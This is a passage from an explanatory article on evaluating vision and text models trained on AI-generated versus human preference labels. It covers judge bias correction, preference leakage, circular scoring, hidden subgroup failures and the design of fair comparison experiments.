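| The same, with a correction | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.4% |
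| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 26.9% |

Adding Qwen's labels for 3,750 pairs to the 1,250 human labels slightly lowered the PickScore but raised the other two scores. Human labels for the same pairs would have been better by all three scores.

About 20 human raters confirmed this in blind comparisons. Excluding ties, the generator trained only on human labels beat the one trained on the mixture 57.3% of the time for visual quality, 58.6% for following the prompt and 56.3% overall. All three 95% intervals are above 50%. The judge's errors therefore made the generator moderately worse.

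Unlike the other run, the mixed run also drew half of every training batch from the 1,250 human-labelled pairs, so the generator trained on each of those pairs three times as often as on each Qwen-labelled pair. This made the run a less demanding test of Qwen's labels, which supplied only half of the training examples, but it also reduced the variety of the data.

Qwen tended to favour images that matched the prompt's content and had a consistent style, and it gave too little weight to photorealism, even when the prompt asked for "8k" or "hyper-detailed". The generator trained on the mixture often drew more stylised pictures than the one trained on human labels. Someone who compared the two sets of pictures could have noticed this difference, which an average score would not have shown, and guessed which labels to check.

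Pham and colleagues' correction applies the difference estimator to the training loss instead of to a judge's total. The generator trains on Qwen's label for every pair, and on the human-labelled pairs the target becomes

target = q + w(z − q)

where q is Qwen's label, z is the human one (each 1 or 0), and w is 2 in these experiments. If Qwen says 1 and people say 0, the target is −1, so training pushes twice as hard against the error. In theory, this removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. Raters preferred the corrected generator to the uncorrected one 54.1% of the time overall, and they still slightly preferred the one trained on human labels alone.

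The researchers also replaced Qwen's verdicts with random labels that were right only half the time. Without correction, the PickScore fell from 21.71 with Qwen's labels to 21.56 with the random ones. The all-human run scored 21.88, so Qwen's score was about halfway between the random and human results. The random labels give a baseline for judging the size of the 0.17 gap between Qwen and people.

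On pairs from another dataset, HPDv2, Qwen agreed with people about 93% of the time. PickScore can't measure the quality of AI labels on these pairs, because the generator's score was 21.61 with both 1,250 and 5,000 human labels.

### When the evaluator shares the labeller's preferences

If GPT-4 labels the training data and also grades the trained model, a high grade might mean only that the model has learned GPT-4's preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in text in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

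The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. If each of two judges gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, the score would be 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6%, equivalent to a split of about 62% and 38%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so leakage doesn't affect every combination.

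| How GPT-4o and Gemini influenced the students | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Students imitated their answers | 23.6% |
| Students trained by DPO on their preference labels | 5.2% |
| Students saw four example answers, with no training | −2.7% |
| Students imitated their answers, but two related models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged | 8.9% |

The DPO row is the closest to a preference dataset because the two models only labelled answers that others had written. A score of 5.2% corresponds to a split of about 53% and 47%. The imbalance is small but almost as large as the difference between human and AI labels in Pham and colleagues' experiment, so it could easily distort such a comparison.

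VLFeedback has both kinds of influence, since GPT-4V wrote some of the answers and all of the labels. GPT-4 also grades MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench, the test for invented details on which Silkie's score rose from 2.89 to 3.02. Both benchmarks give the grader reference information, which limits the effect of style. A script can mark MME's yes-or-no answers without an AI judge, so Silkie's gains there are better evidence.

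Asking the judge to be fair is unlikely to solve the problem. The judges were not much better than chance at recognising their own students' writing, and were often worse. A small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students had clearly picked up recognisable habits. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the GPT–Gemini leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on subjective ones, such as writing. This is relevant to images because most comparisons between them are subjective.

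Automatic image scorers can create a similar circularity. PickScore was trained on human choices in Pick-a-Pic, so it may favour images from a generator trained on the same choices. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), SDXL trained on Pick-a-Pic beat the original SDXL on 72.6% of prompts according to PickScore, but only 60.7% according to CLIP and 50.9% according to a model that scores only beauty. The scorers measure different things, so the lower figures don't show that PickScore was wrong, but a team's choice of scorer could determine its conclusion.

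Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to select their 5,000 pairs and to score the results. To check for circularity, they repeated the experiment with randomly selected pairs. The corrected generator still beat the uncorrected one, and by a wider margin on ImageReward.

Human evaluators don't fully remove the problem. If the annotators who made the reference labels preferred fluent wrong answers, evaluators with the same preference will also favor a policy that produces them. Evaluators who check each answer against a list of facts are much less likely to make this mistake.

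### Same labels, different policies

A policy's score also depends on the training algorithm, the size of the model, the amount of compute and many smaller settings. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, a modified DPO raised SDXL's win rate on the HPSv2 scorer from 73.3% to 82.7%, with training data from the same set of human choices. That improvement is larger than most differences researchers report between human and AI labels.

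How useful a judge's feedback appears can also depend on the training algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained generators on feedback from GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, using both DPO and DDPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. When the six resulting generators were ranked, with 1 as the best, the two trained on GPT-4o's feedback had average ranks of 2.20 and 2.28. Those trained on Claude's feedback averaged 3.00 with DPO and 5.17 with DDPO. A team that tried only DDPO might have blamed Claude's judgement for a result that depended heavily on the algorithm.

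A policy can get worse even when people provide every label, because correct labels on pairs of bad images still teach a generator to imitate the less bad one. Pham and colleagues ranked the Pick-a-Pic pairs by PickScore and gradually added pairs from further down the ranking. The generator trained only on human labels deteriorated, which they attribute to the low quality of the added pairs.

### Harm that an average hides

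Training on all of VLFeedback made no significant difference to Silkie's safety, because the dataset contains so few red-teaming prompts. When Li and colleagues trained on those prompts alone, the average safety score rose from 5.71 to 7.19 and the score for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers) rose from 2.14 to 5.31. The main experiment, which used the full dataset, couldn't show that the red-teaming labels were useful, and it might also have missed the problem if most of them had been wrong.

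An overall win rate can hide poor results on a rare type of image. Suppose medical scans make up 2% of a test, and training on AI labels gives the policy a 60% win rate on everything else but only 30% on scans. The overall win rate is 0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 30%, or 59.4%. A test with 400 prompts would include about eight scans, which is too few to show the problem.

Improvements in one ability can also hide losses in another when a paper reports only the improvements. POVID, a method that trains on answers with deliberately inserted errors, raised the chatbot LLaVA-1.5's score on MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented details, from 2.42 to 2.69. But it cut the chatbot's MME perception score from 1510.7 to 1423.9.

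Accuracy on yes-or-no questions should be reported separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". If a benchmark has more "yes" questions, a model that says "yes" more often will score higher even if it interprets the images no better. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, note that models like LLaVA tend to answer "yes" too often. They argue that AI-made preference data contains style and length biases, so they built 30,000 pairs in which the rejected answer contains a planted error but matches the accepted one in style and length. Training on these pairs reduced the tendency to say "yes".

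### When the policy's performance is enough

When the only decision is which of two finished policies to release, developers can reasonably judge them by performance, regardless of how many training labels were wrong, because users deal with the policy and never see the labels. This requires a test that resembles the policy's real use, with an evaluator that had no part in the labelling and enough examples of any rare failure that would be serious.

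Silkie's performance after DPO on VLFeedback is a poor reason to trust the dataset for later uses. VLFeedback was still being used in 2026 to train reward models that had little in common with Silkie. Errors that did no visible harm in one round of DPO could do much more in a reward model, because a policy optimised against that model will be pushed towards outputs it wrongly scores highly.

A good result also doesn't show which labels are wrong. Chatbots trained on UltraFeedback did well on standard tests despite the dataset's scoring error, and Argilla's staff found the error only by reading examples. A bad result could come from the labels, the pairs or the training method, and finding out which requires further experiments.

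### Designing a fair comparison

The best available test is to train the same policy several times on the same pairs and change only the labels. *AIR* (2025) takes this approach for text, starting every run from the same model, training with one pass of ordinary DPO on 30,000 pairs, and varying the annotator, the instructions or the answer pairs separately.

For an image or vision-language dataset, a team could take 5,000 random pairs and have people label them, which takes about 83 hours at a minute a pair. Those labels also serve as an audit sample. The team would then train on each of these versions:

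| Labels on the same 5,000 pairs | What the comparison with AI labels measures |
|---|---|
| Human labels | How much the judge's errors cost |
| AI labels shuffled across the pairs | Whether the judge's verdicts contribute anything |
| The answer from the generally better model | Whether verdicts on individual answers add anything |
| The longer answer, for text | Whether length could explain the result |

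If either labeller calls a pair a tie, the team should drop that pair from every version. It should also count the dropped pairs, because a judge that labels many pairs as ties will look better on those that remain. The team should choose the training settings on separate prompts, give every version the same number of tuning attempts, and run each version several times with different random seeds.

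With 83% agreement, human and AI labels differ on only 850 of the 5,000 pairs, so policies trained on the two sets may be almost the same. Training only on the pairs where the labels conflict makes differences easier to detect, but it exaggerates their effect on the full dataset, and disputed pairs include many near-ties. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports a text experiment that used this method, in which labels from an automatic score produced the better policy. The result also depends on who evaluates the policies, since an evaluator with the same preferences as the automatic score would favour the policy trained on its labels.

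The evaluation should use questions with factual answers wherever possible, and blind human comparisons for the rest. *LPOI* (2025) had three crowd workers compare two chatbots' answers to each of 80 image questions and reported how well the workers agreed. Eighty comparisons are enough to find a large difference between policies, but an observed win rate of 60% would have an interval from 49% to 70%. A team needs roughly 400 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%, which is about what Pham and colleagues observed.

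It needs about the same number for every subgroup in which a difference of that size would matter, and it should choose the subgroups before looking at the results. If the AI-labelled policy does worse on medical scans, for example, people should review the scan pairs where the human and AI labels disagree, since those are the most likely cause.
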